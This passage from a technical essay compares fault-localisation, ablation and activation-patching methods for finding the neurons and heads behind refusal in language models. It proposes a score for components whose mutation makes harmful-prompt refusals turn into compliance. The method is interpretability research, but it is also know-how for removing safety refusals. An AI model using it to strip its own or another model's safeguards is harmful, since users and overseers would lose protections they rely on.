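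This score ignores how many failing tests a mutant affects. A mutant that changed just one of the four wrong answers and nothing else would also get 1, whereas the Ochiai formula would give it 0.5. That may be why Ochiai did better in the main experiment, on 109 bugs in small networks that people had posted on the programming forum Stack Overflow. These are the numbers of bugs for which deepmufl ranked a faulty layer first:

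| Formula | Counting only right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes | Counting any change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis, default score | 42 | 26 |
| Metallaxis, Ochiai score | 47 | 37 |
| MUSE | 53 | – |

The best of four other tools found 30 of the bugs, and deepmufl with MUSE found 21 that all four missed. It still found 49 with a random half of the mutants, in about half the time. This is good evidence that mutants can help locate bugs. But Ghanbari and colleagues did not compare deepmufl with a random ordering of the layers, which would be right half the time in a two-layer network. The test was also narrow, since 80 of the 109 bugs were wrong activation functions, which some of the operators can directly replace.

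Sampling mutants would not save as much computation in a language model either. Ghanbari and colleagues kept at least one mutant for every layer, so they tested fewer mutants per layer but just as many layers. In a language model, most of the computation would come from testing at least one mutant for each of the hundreds of thousands of neurons.

A later comparison makes fault localisation look harder. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested four tools, not including deepmufl, on 22 faulty networks. The best tool, DeepFD, identified on average only 31% of the faults that the known fix corrected. Because a network can have more than one good fix, they also searched for alternatives by changing one setting at a time, training each variant ten times and keeping those that did at least as well as the known fix. They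 found 13 for one bug. When they also counted alternative fixes as correct answers, DeepFD's average rose to 61%.

So even a fault may have no single true location, because whoever fixed it could have fixed it in any of several places.

### A refusal is not a bug

A model that refuses harmful requests as intended has no fault to find. Every test passes, so $n_f$ is zero and both formulas divide by zero.

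One could get around this by relabelling the tests, treating each refusal as a "failing" test and each answer to a harmless prompt as a "passing" one. MUSE would then assign high scores to components whose mutants stop refusing but still answer harmless prompts as before. These scores can be computed, but the reasoning behind them no longer holds. A random change to a program hardly ever makes a failing test pass, so when one does, the changed line is very probably involved in the bug. Refusals are much easier to remove. A mutation may stop one by damaging the network's ability to detect harm, process the question or write a sentence.

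Metallaxis has a different problem. It ranks a line of code highly when mutants of that line resemble the bug, but the search for safety behaviour has no bug to compare them with.

Results for refusal also cannot be checked against a known answer. Ghanbari and colleagues could compare each ranking with a posted fix, but refusal comes from training, and no one has a list of the neurons that came to produce it. deepmufl cannot detect mistakes in the training data or the learning rate, because a trained network contains no record of them. An experiment on a finished model can at most show what refusal depends on now, which may have little to do with where it came from.

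Something in MUSE is still worth keeping, namely the subtraction. The following score is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published method. Take $n_r$ harmful prompts that the original model refuses and $n_h$ harmless prompts that it answers well. For a mutant $m$ of a component $c$, let $r_m$ be the number of refusals that turn into compliance and $h_m$ the number of harmless answers that change. Then

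$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|M(c)|}\sum_{m \in M(c)}\left(\frac{r_m}{n_r} - \frac{h_m}{n_h}\right).$$

Suppose mutating component A flips 40 of 100 refusals and changes 5 of 100 harmless answers, while mutating component B flips 60 refusals and changes 58 harmless answers. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives A a score of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 and B a score of 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02. Counting only flipped refusals would rank B first, although the model seems to depend on B for nearly everything.

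*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) describes a fault localisation tool called UMLAUT that reported a faulty activation function in every program it examined. This gave it the best detection rate for that kind of fault, but its reports were useless for telling faulty programs from sound ones.

The closest published precedent for the adapted score is Ghanbari's *Decomposition of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). His method, Incite, mutates neurons in a working network to measure how much each contributes to a chosen output. It then extracts the neurons that contribute most to each output as a separate module. In classifiers, the modules for different outputs overlapped by 72% on average. If refusal shares neurons with other behaviours to this extent, a score without the second term would rank many shared neurons highly.

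B's score of 0.02 is almost the same as the zero that an idle neuron would get, even though B is far from idle, so it would be better to report the two shares alongside their difference. The ranking also depends on weighting the two shares equally. If harmless changes counted for less than about 0.38 as much as flipped refusals, B would score higher than A. MUSE's own rule wouldn't provide a fixed weight, because its result depends on all the mutants in the experiment. If A and B were the only components, with one mutant each, the weight would be 100/63, or about 1.6, and A would score 0.32 and B −0.32. Adding a third component would change both scores.

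Averaging over mutants brings back the problem of useless ones, because mutants that change no answers lower the average. Suppose the figures for A come from blocking it, and halving its output changes no answers. The average over both mutants is 0.175, half the earlier value, although A itself has not changed. Moon and colleagues avoid this in MUSE by averaging only over mutants that change at least one test result. For refusal, that would discard useful information, since it matters whether the behaviour survives a mild alteration. A simpler solution is to rank the components separately for each operator and average only over repeated random draws.

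Small differences in score shouldn't count for much either. With 100 prompts of each kind, A's score has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish A from B but too large to distinguish 0.35 from 0.30.

### When has an answer changed?

A classifier outputs a label, so a change is easy to recognise. For networks that output numbers, deepmufl treats two outputs as equal if they differ by no more than 0.001. Text has no obvious equivalent to this threshold. A tiny change to the weights can replace one word with a synonym, which may alter everything after it. If any difference in wording counted as a change, almost every mutant could change almost every answer, and the score would barely distinguish one component from another.

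In the deepmufl results, Metallaxis found more bugs when it counted only changes between right and wrong, which supports a stricter rule. Ghanbari and colleagues point out that an earlier study of ordinary programs found the opposite, so the result may be specific to networks. But for text, it is hard to see how the looser rule could work at all.

For a harmful prompt, only a change from refusing to helping should count as a flip. Reworded refusals and gibberish should not count. A person or another model would have to read the whole answer and decide whether it refuses, helps or does neither. The refusal gap can't distinguish these cases, because a mutant that has lost the ability to write may also have lost its preference for "Sorry". If component B had produced mostly gibberish, this rule would have removed many of its 60 flips before any subtraction.

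Harmless prompts need a different test. Some have checkable answers, such as a sum, a capital city or a short program that must run. Here, an answer counts as changed if it is no longer correct or if the model now refuses. For an open request, such as a poem about autumn, a judge has to decide whether the new poem still does what the user asked. The tests for harmful and harmless prompts should be equally strict. If a judge read the refusals for meaning but a program compared the harmless answers word for word, A might have 70 changed answers instead of 5. Its score would drop to −0.30, and it would look like a component that damages everything.

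The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. If the harmless set contains only sums and questions about capital cities, a component that handles the topic of explosives could be mistaken for a refusal component. Harmless questions about fireworks, mining or the history of dynamite would be much more likely to reveal the mistake.

Most chatbots also pick their words partly at random, so the original model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If 3 of 100 refusals flip when the unaltered model simply runs again, then 3 flips from a mutant are not evidence that the mutation had an effect. Always taking the highest-scoring token removes this randomness, but a flip is still all or nothing. A mutant that cuts the refusal gap on a prompt from 5 to 1 will probably not flip the response, while one that moves it from 0.5 to −0.5 may flip it with a much smaller effect. Counting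 flips therefore favours components that act on borderline prompts. Measuring the average fall in the gap would avoid that, but the gap depends only on the first word.

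## What do ablation and activation patching measure, and why can they disagree?

How far a refusal gap falls depends on which component an experimenter alters and what value replaces its output. An experimenter can't simply remove a neuron, because later layers need a value from it as input. Ablation replaces the neuron's value with one that carries no information about the current prompt, while activation patching uses the value the neuron has on another prompt.

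The direct effect has the same form in both cases. Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on prompt $x$, and let $\beta$ be the constant that turns it into a direct contribution to the gap. Replacing the activation with a value $r$ changes the gap directly by

$$\beta\,(r - a(x)).$$

Indirect effects through later components add to this. The methods differ in their choice of $r$, and this choice alone can make the same neuron look vital or useless.

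### What to leave in a component's place

Zero ablation sets $r$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation takes the activation from one prompt drawn at random from such a set. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that disturbs the model least:

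$$a^* = \arg\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_r(x),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's output, $M_r(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $r$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ on prompts from a set $D$. No formula gives the best $r$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Suppose a neuron has $\beta = 0.5$ and an activation of 4 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, zero ablation lowers the gap by 2. Mean ablation over an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts replaces the activation with 3 and lowers the gap by 0.5. Resampling from the same mix lowers the gap by 1 half of the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the reference set contains only harmful prompts, the mean is 4 and mean ablation has no effect.

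Zero ablation gives the largest number partly because it also removes the activation of 2 that the neuron has even on harmless prompts, which later layers may rely on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference set, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). That is usually an advantage, because it preserves grammar and everything else the prompts share.

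This kind of ablation can mislead in experiments on refusal. If every prompt in the reference set is harmful, harmfulness doesn't vary across the set, so the ablation doesn't remove it. Optimal ablation has the same weakness. If every prompt in $D$ is harmful, the constant that disturbs the model least may well be one that signals harm, and the model will keep refusing. An experiment on refusal therefore needs harmless prompts in the reference set too.

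Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. It can delete information the model needs, or it can "spoof" later layers by giving them information that is wrong or that contradicts the rest of the prompt. Replacing an activation with zero or its mean deletes the same information about the current prompt as replacing it with the optimal constant, so any extra damage must come from spoofing.

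Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task called indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction, but that doesn't guarantee differences this large. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task came from inserting an unusual value rather than from losing the component's information.

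The order of the components also changed with the type of ablation. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one based on activations from a matched prompt with different names, which is a form of activation patching. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. So zero ablation and patching could rank the same model's components rather differently on the same task.

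### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching takes three forward passes, that is, three runs of the model from input to logits. Let $A$ be the harmful prompt about a bomb and $B$ the matched harmless prompt. The experimenter runs the model on $A$ and saves the component's activation, then runs it on $B$ to get the normal refusal gap for that prompt. The third pass is on $B$ again, but with the saved activation from $A$ in place of the component's own. Researchers call this direction denoising, because it restores a value from the run that shows the behaviour. The recovered effect is

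$$\text{restored} = \frac{F(B;\, a \leftarrow a(A)) - F(B)}{F(A) - F(B)},$$

where $F(B;\, a \leftarrow a(A))$ is the gap in the third pass. The opposite direction, noising, inserts the harmless activation into the harmful run:

$$\text{lost} = \frac{F(A) - F(A;\, a \leftarrow a(B))}{F(A) - F(B)}.$$

Suppose the gap is 5 on $A$ and −3 on $B$, a total difference of 8. Restoring the component's harmful value on $B$ raises the gap from −3 to −1, which recovers 2/8, or 25%, of that difference. Inserting its harmless value on $A$ lowers the gap from 5 to 4, which removes 1/8, or 12.5%.

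Papers compute this percentage in different ways. The "logit difference recovered" that Miller and colleagues describe divides the altered score by the original without subtracting a baseline. By that measure, the second experiment keeps 4/5, or 80%, of the gap, whereas subtracting the baseline gives 87.5%.

The same component scores 25% in one direction and 12.5% in the other because restoring a value tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the difference with logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a model refuses only when one component registers a dangerous topic and another registers a request for instructions. Restoring either one alone in a harmless run does nothing, because the other is still missing, but corrupting either one in a harmful run stops the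 refusal. If either component is enough to cause a refusal, as with the two alarm buttons, restoring one triggers the refusal, and corrupting one does nothing because the other still works.

Real components rarely behave like clean logic gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the mismatch with an interaction term:

$$I = F(A) - F(A;\, a \leftarrow a(B)) - F(B;\, a \leftarrow a(A)) + F(B).$$

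In the example, $I$ = 5 − 4 + 1 − 3 = −1. The effect of corrupting a component always equals the effect of restoring it plus $I$, so here it is 2 − 1 = 1. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its harmful state, as expected if other components can do the same job. If the interaction is positive, the component depends on the others for its full effect.

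Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996, on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. When the prompts differed more, the correlation in the same model dropped to about 0.5. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the task with names and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task with years.

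Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the prompts, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how sharply the rest of the model's computation curves. Because this limit depends on distances between activations, it may be large even for prompts that differ by one word. Changing "model" to "bomb", for example, may move the activations a long way, since it turns an answer into a refusal. They did not test refusal, so anyone who patches refusal components in only one direction is assuming that the two directions agree.

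### Following one route, and saving time

An ordinary patch changes what every later component receives, while path patching changes what only one chosen later component receives. This can distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. For example, component P might affect refusal only through component Q, or it might affect refusal directly while Q also amplifies P's output. Patching P and Q in turn gives similar results in both cases, but patching only the direct path from P to the output has no effect in the first case and some effect in the second.

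Measuring the effect of a neuron's direct path to the output needs no extra run. If we ignore the rescaling step before the logits, patching this path alone changes the gap by $\beta$ times the neuron's contrast. If patching the whole neuron changes the gap by 2 and the direct path accounts for 0.5, the other 1.5 must involve later components. Tracing that remainder takes a lot of computation, because the number of complete paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units, such as the residual stream at a given layer, and patching single paths only at the end.

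Even ordinary patching is slow when the units are neurons, because each neuron needs its own altered run for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the slope of the refusal gap as the activation changes:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(a(A) - a(B)\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{B}.$$

One backward pass computes this slope for all the neurons, so each pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

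The estimate is good if the gap changes almost linearly between the two activations. But suppose the gap stays constant until a neuron's activation passes 2, then jumps by 3. If the activation goes from 0 to 4, the true effect is 3, but attribution patching would estimate no effect because the slope at 0 is zero.

Errors like this can be severe in practice. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the task with names, and found a correlation of only 0.006 for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large. The paper's own method reached 0.956. It needs the same amount of computation but treats some of the nonlinear steps, such as attention weights, as constants in the backward pass. The paper singles this case out, so it probably isn't typical. Still, a researcher who ranks neurons with a gradient should check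 the top-ranked ones with exact patching, along with a sample of lower-ranked ones in case the estimate missed something.

### Copying weights instead of activations

A component can also matter in activation space because it passes on a signal that something else produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish components that produce a signal from those that pass it on. They use a base model and a copy that has been trained further to specialise in some behaviour. They copy one component's weights from the specialised model into the base model, then run the patched model on the same input.

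To score the result, they need a measure $s(M, x)$ of how strongly model $M$ shows the behaviour on input $x$. They chose one instruction at a time, such as to answer in capital letters, and found the average direction in which the instruction moves the specialised model's residual stream. The measure is how closely a model's own state lines up with that direction. The score of component $c$ is the average share of the difference between the two models that its weights restore:

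$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{s(M_{\text{base}}^{c},\, x) - s(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{s(M_{\text{spec}},\, x) - s(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}\right],$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{c}$ is the base model with the specialised weights for $c$. They also compute an activation score, which has the same form but copies the component's activation from the specialised model and leaves the weights alone.

A toy network shows how the scores can disagree. An early neuron outputs 0 in the base model and 3 in the specialised one, because training changed its weights. A later head, which training did not change, doubles the neuron's output. The behaviour score is the head's output, so it is 0 in the base model and 6 in the specialised one.

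Copying either the head's or the neuron's activation into the base model restores the full output of 6, so both components score 1 under activation patching. Copying the head's weights changes nothing, because they are the same in both models and the neuron still sends 0, so the head's weight score is 0. Copying the neuron's weights makes it send 3, which the head doubles to 6, so the neuron's weight score is 1. The head affects the output, but only by doubling the signal that the neuron's weights produce.

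Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with the capital letters instruction. Activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads alone brought little of it back. Restoring the neurons from the weight-patching list brought back much more. The researchers also traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads, and these neurons overlapped substantially with that list.

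This is fairly good evidence for a division between sources and relays, although one design choice may exaggerate the division. For each attention head, Sun and colleagues copy only two of the four groups of weights, because several heads can share the other two. If training wrote part of the behaviour into the shared weights, their method does not attribute that part to any head.

The score is also narrower than ablation, because it measures only what the extra training changed. Suppose the base model could already recognise dangerous requests, and safety training only connected this ability to the word "Sorry". Weight patching would then give the recognising neurons a score of zero, even though the finished model could not refuse without them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* used a similar transplant to look for refusal, so the same caution applies.

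### When every patch works and no ablation does

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves exactly how patching and ablation differ in a simplified model. The decision depends on the sign of a score that adds up the components' contributions:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i\, a_i(x).$$

For refusal, a positive score can stand for refusing and a negative one for complying. Patching component $i$ from $A$ into $B$ then changes the score on $B$ by

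$$\beta_i\,\big(a_i(A) - a_i(B)\big),$$

and ablating the component on $B$ changes it by

$$-\beta_i\, a_i(B).$$

The proof mainly substitutes $a_i(A)$ (for patching) or 0 (for ablation) for $r$ in the general formula. Patching measures the difference in a component's activation between the two prompts, while ablation measures its activation on the altered prompt, $B$. Neither effect limits the size of the other. If a neuron's activation is 3 on both prompts, patching it does nothing, but ablating it removes $3\beta$. If its activation is 3 on $A$ and 0 on $B$, patching adds $3\beta$ and ablation does nothing.

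Khemais also constructs a case with redundant components where every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does. The smallest version has two components, each with $\beta = 1$. Both have an activation of 1 on the harmful prompt and −0.5 on the harmless one, and $b$ is 0. The first three rows of this table give Khemais's result in terms of refusal, and the last three apply the same arithmetic to the harmful prompt:

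| Prompt | Alteration | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Complies |
| Harmless | Patch one component with its harmful value | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Refuses |
| Harmless | Ablate one component | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Complies |
| Harmful | None | 1 + 1 = 2 | Refuses |
| Harmful | Patch one component with its harmless value | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | Refuses |
| Harmful | Ablate one component | 0 + 1 = 1 | Refuses |

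Either component can trigger a refusal by itself, and removing just one doesn't stop the model from refusing. Patching only on harmless prompts would therefore identify two powerful refusal components, while ablation alone would identify none. On the harmful prompt, though, neither patching nor ablating a single component stops the refusal. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which prompt the experimenter alters, and papers that compare the two methods should say so.

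The result assumes that the components' contributions add up, that altering one component leaves the others unchanged, and that the decision depends on a linear score. The second assumption is the weak one, because later components in a transformer compute their activations from the altered residual stream and sometimes compensate for the loss. Khemais derives the resulting error for an attention head and the feed-forward neurons in the same layer. Ablating the head generally causes an error because it changes the neurons' input. Ablating only the feed-forward part causes no error if that layer feeds the output directly.

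Khemais tested the theory on small transformers with three or four layers. In the main task, the network reads three pairs of keys and values, then a marker and one more symbol. The marker sets the format, which determines whether the symbol is the key to look up or the network must first undo a fixed scrambling of the keys. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward layer from one format into the other moved the score by 104% of the difference between the two runs (the median over 20 pairs) and flipped the answer 85% of the time. After Khemais edited the weights to remove the directions in which this output differed between the formats, 57% of answers in the receiving format were still correct.

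The two methods do disagree here, though less than in the construction, because an ablation that spoils 43% of answers is hardly evidence that the layer is dispensable. Khemais also treats the figure above 100% as a sign of redundancy, which the construction doesn't support. Each patch there moves the score from −1 to 0.5, half the way to 2. When contributions simply add up, one patch can overshoot only if the other components push the score in the opposite direction.

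The error from the second assumption was also large enough to matter. Across 39 ablations, the simplified model's predictions became less accurate as the measured interaction between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A threshold that seemed to clearly separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed when Khemais added the other 25. The networks in the main task had no final rescaling step, so the linear score was exact, which it isn't in an ordinary language model.

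### A patch through an unused direction

Many researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, and the patch replaces only the part of the activations that lies along it. A popular method, distributed alignment search, uses training to find a direction whose patch produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the desired output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

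Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that returns its input unchanged. For an input $x$, the neurons have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The input reaches the output only through the third neuron, because the first is disconnected (it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output) and the second is dormant (it could affect the output but is always 0).

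Running the network on 1 gives $(1, 0, 1)$. We then patch in the activations from the run on 5 along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of the two neurons. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third neuron, the only one that carries the signal, is still 1.

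The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the correct name. Patching a trained direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for that name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore reduced the patch's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on that part.

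*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this last test would also reject the third neuron, the honest one in the toy network. Part of that neuron's direction lies where the output weights cancel out, and without that part, patching from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This is a strong objection. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in the toy example are artificial, because rotating the axes can swap the illusory and honest directions. They argue that the labels are less arbitrary in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

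Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch flipped only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. The low flip rate makes the example less impressive, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction has so much more effect than patching the whole layer that contains it.

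Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that when an activation vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In tests on 14 models, directions found by distributed alignment search with its usual training objective had a larger effect than the whole vector on almost all tasks when the patch was applied just before the output. Changing the objective to match the whole vector's effect removed most of the excess. The excess therefore came largely from training for a larger effect and was not evidence of more precise localisation.

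They advise reporting how the effect of patching a direction compares with the effect of patching everything at the same place. This comparison would have exposed the problem with the direction in GPT-2, but it would have missed the toy example, where patching the illusory direction and patching the whole vector both turn a 1 into a 5. The check can show that an effect is too big, but an effect of the right size may still come through the wrong direction.

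The direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* may be less exposed to this problem, because it is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and was not trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching such a direction should produce approximately no excess if all the pairs of prompts shift the activations along one line. They did not study ablating a direction or adding it to a run, so their result doesn't cover those experiments.

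Working with single neurons doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose that, between a harmless prompt and a harmful one, one neuron's contribution to the refusal gap rises by 2 and another neuron's in the same layer falls by 2. Patching the first neuron alone raises the gap by 2 and could put that neuron near the top of a ranking. The neuron does push towards refusal, but on this pair of prompts the second neuron cancels its contribution, so patching the whole layer has no direct effect on the gap. An experimenter would notice this only by patching the layer as well.

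## Which mutation operators are ablations under another name?

Liu and colleagues ablated the neurons they had linked to refusal in Qwen3-4B by setting the neurons' outgoing weights to zero. Ma and colleagues had defined the same edit for image classifiers in 2018 and called it neuron effect block. So at least one mutation operator is a zero ablation under a software-testing name. The other operators range from close variants of ablation to changes that no ablation makes, and their names don't reliably indicate which are which.

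### What each operator does to a neuron's output

A simple neuron adds the vector

$$a\,w = f(z)\,w, \qquad z = u \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is its input, $u$ its incoming weights, $b$ its bias, $f$ its activation function and $w$ its vector of outgoing weights. An operator can change what the neuron computes, by altering $u$, $b$ or $f$, or what it writes, by altering $w$. The table covers Ma and colleagues' eight operators and the two inhibitors that Kim and colleagues added. A prime marks weights that the operator has reordered or shrunk, and $\epsilon$ is random noise.

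| Operator | Contribution after the mutation | Counterpart in ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron effect block | $0$ | Zero ablation, exactly |
| Neuron inhibitor | $(1-\lambda)\,a\,w$ | Partial zero ablation |
| Weight inhibitor | $f(u' \cdot h + b)\,w$ or $a\,w'$ | None, unless it shrinks all of $w$ equally |
| Neuron activation inverse | $f(-z)\,w$ | With ReLU, zero ablation while the neuron is active; none while it is silent |
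| Gaussian fuzzing | $f((u+\epsilon) \cdot h + b)\,w$ or $a\,(w+\epsilon)$ | None |
| Weight shuffling | $f(u' \cdot h + b)\,w$ | None |
| Neuron switch | $a_j w_i$ and $a_i w_j$ in place of $a_i w_i$ and $a_j w_j$ | None |
| Activation function removal | $z\,w$ | None |
| Layer deactivation | $0$ for every component in the layer | Zero ablation of the layer, in a transformer |
| Layer addition | The old contributions plus new ones | None |

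The match in the first row is exact. Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing the weights and rerunning the model gives the same values everywhere in the network as keeping the weights and replacing the component's output by hand. The component computes its activation before the outgoing weights are applied, so editing those weights can't change it. If the two methods give different results for the same neuron, the code probably has a mistake.

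When an experimenter mutates several neurons at once, an inhibitor can differ from inserting scaled-down recorded activations. Suppose a neuron outputs 4, and a neuron in the next layer copies it and also outputs 4. If the mutation halves both neurons' outgoing weights, the first passes on 2, so the second computes 2 and passes on 1. Inserting half of each recorded activation would make the second neuron pass on 2 instead. Full blocking avoids this difference because both methods make every blocked neuron pass on 0, whatever its input.

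Blocks have the same drawback as zero ablation, which is that they also remove the part of an activation that is common across prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average. An inhibitor removes the same fraction of both parts. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, which none of the ten operators does.

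Neuron switch is closer to patching than to ablation, since each neuron gets a real activation, but one that belongs to a different neuron on the same prompt. If $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the constants that turn the two activations into direct contributions to the refusal gap, the switch changes the gap directly by

$$(a_j - a_i)(\beta_i - \beta_j).$$

This is zero if the two neurons are equally active or push equally hard towards refusal, however much they both matter. A neuron's score under this operator therefore depends heavily on which neuron it is paired with.

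After weight shuffling, a neuron still responds to the prompt, but to a pattern it did not learn in training, so it may carry wrong information rather than none.

Gaussian fuzzing of a neuron's outgoing weights $w$ measures something different from ablation, although it looks like a milder version of it. Let $d$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the gap, so that $\beta = d \cdot w$. Adding noise $\epsilon$ to $w$ changes the direct contribution of a neuron with activation $a$ by $a\,(d \cdot \epsilon)$, which does not depend on $\beta$. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 4, one with $\beta = 0.5$ and the other with $\beta = 0$. Blocking the first lowers the gap by 2, and blocking the second does nothing. If $d$ has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, fuzzing either neuron changes the gap by about 0.4, up or down at random. Averaging over many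 draws brings both changes towards zero, so it would not reveal the difference between the neurons either.

*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) introduces Mure, a tool for faster mutation testing that works with fuzzing, activation inverse, shuffling and effect block. Of these, only effect block is an ablation, so pooling Mure's mutants to score a neuron would mix an ablation with three other experiments.

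### Neurons with a gate

Ma and colleagues wrote their definitions for neurons with one set of incoming weights. Most current language models, including Qwen3-4B, use gated neurons, which have two. The neuron computes a gate value $g$ and a second value $p$ from the same input, and its activation is

$$a = f(g)\,p.$$

Here $f$ is usually a smooth variant of ReLU such as SiLU, which multiplies $g$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $g$. If $g$ is 2 and $p$ is 3, $f(g)$ is about 1.76 and the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28.

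The instruction to flip the sign before the activation function is now ambiguous. Flipping only $g$ gives −0.72. Flipping only $p$ gives −5.28, a full reversal that has twice the direct effect of zero ablation. Flipping both gives 0.72, which is nearly the same as blocking the neuron. DeepMAACC, a tool described in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025), implements activation inverse by multiplying all of a neuron's weights and its bias by −1. Applied to a gated neuron, that rule would most naturally flip both values, so activation inverse would have almost the same effect as blocking, though it sounds much harsher.

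The effect of shrinking weights also depends on whether they are incoming or outgoing. Halving this neuron's outgoing weights halves its contribution. Halving both sets of incoming weights shrinks both the gate and the second value, so the activation falls from 5.28 to 1.10, about a fifth of its original value. Blocking can depend on the side too. With all incoming weights and the bias at zero, ReLU and SiLU output 0, but the sigmoid, an older activation function, outputs 0.5, so the neuron keeps sending a constant signal. Editing the outgoing weights avoids these complications, which is a good reason to prefer it.

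A similar mistake is possible with attention heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a natural but incorrect way to zero a head, which is to overwrite a slice of the attention layer's output. The layer's output weights have already mixed the heads together by then, so this removes an arbitrary part of the mixture. On a copying task, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, which zeroes the head before the mixing, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Effect block must likewise zero the output weights that read from the head.

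### Every token, every prompt

A weight edit changes a neuron at every token of every prompt and answer, while an activation patch changes one run, often at a single token. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "bomb" in the middle of a request, and attention heads later carry its signal to the last token. Zeroing the neuron only at the last token would change nothing, because it is inactive there. Effect block could stop the refusal, because it also acts on the neuron at "bomb". An ablation therefore has to zero the activation at every position to reproduce effect block.

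One advantage of this reach is that a mutant, as a complete model, can write a whole answer for a judge to read. With a patch, the two runs start producing different words after the first token, so positions in one run no longer have obvious matches in the other. Weight edits therefore make it easier to check whether a change in the refusal gap changes what the model finally does.

The disadvantage is that an ordinary weight edit can't use activations from a second prompt. It can multiply a neuron's activation by a constant or set it to a fixed value, but it can't insert the value the neuron would have had if the user had asked about a model instead of a bomb.

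### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablations and patches on a common scale. Let a component's activation be $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on its matched partner. Call their midpoint $m$ and let $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the activation to any value $v$ gives the dose

$$\delta(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

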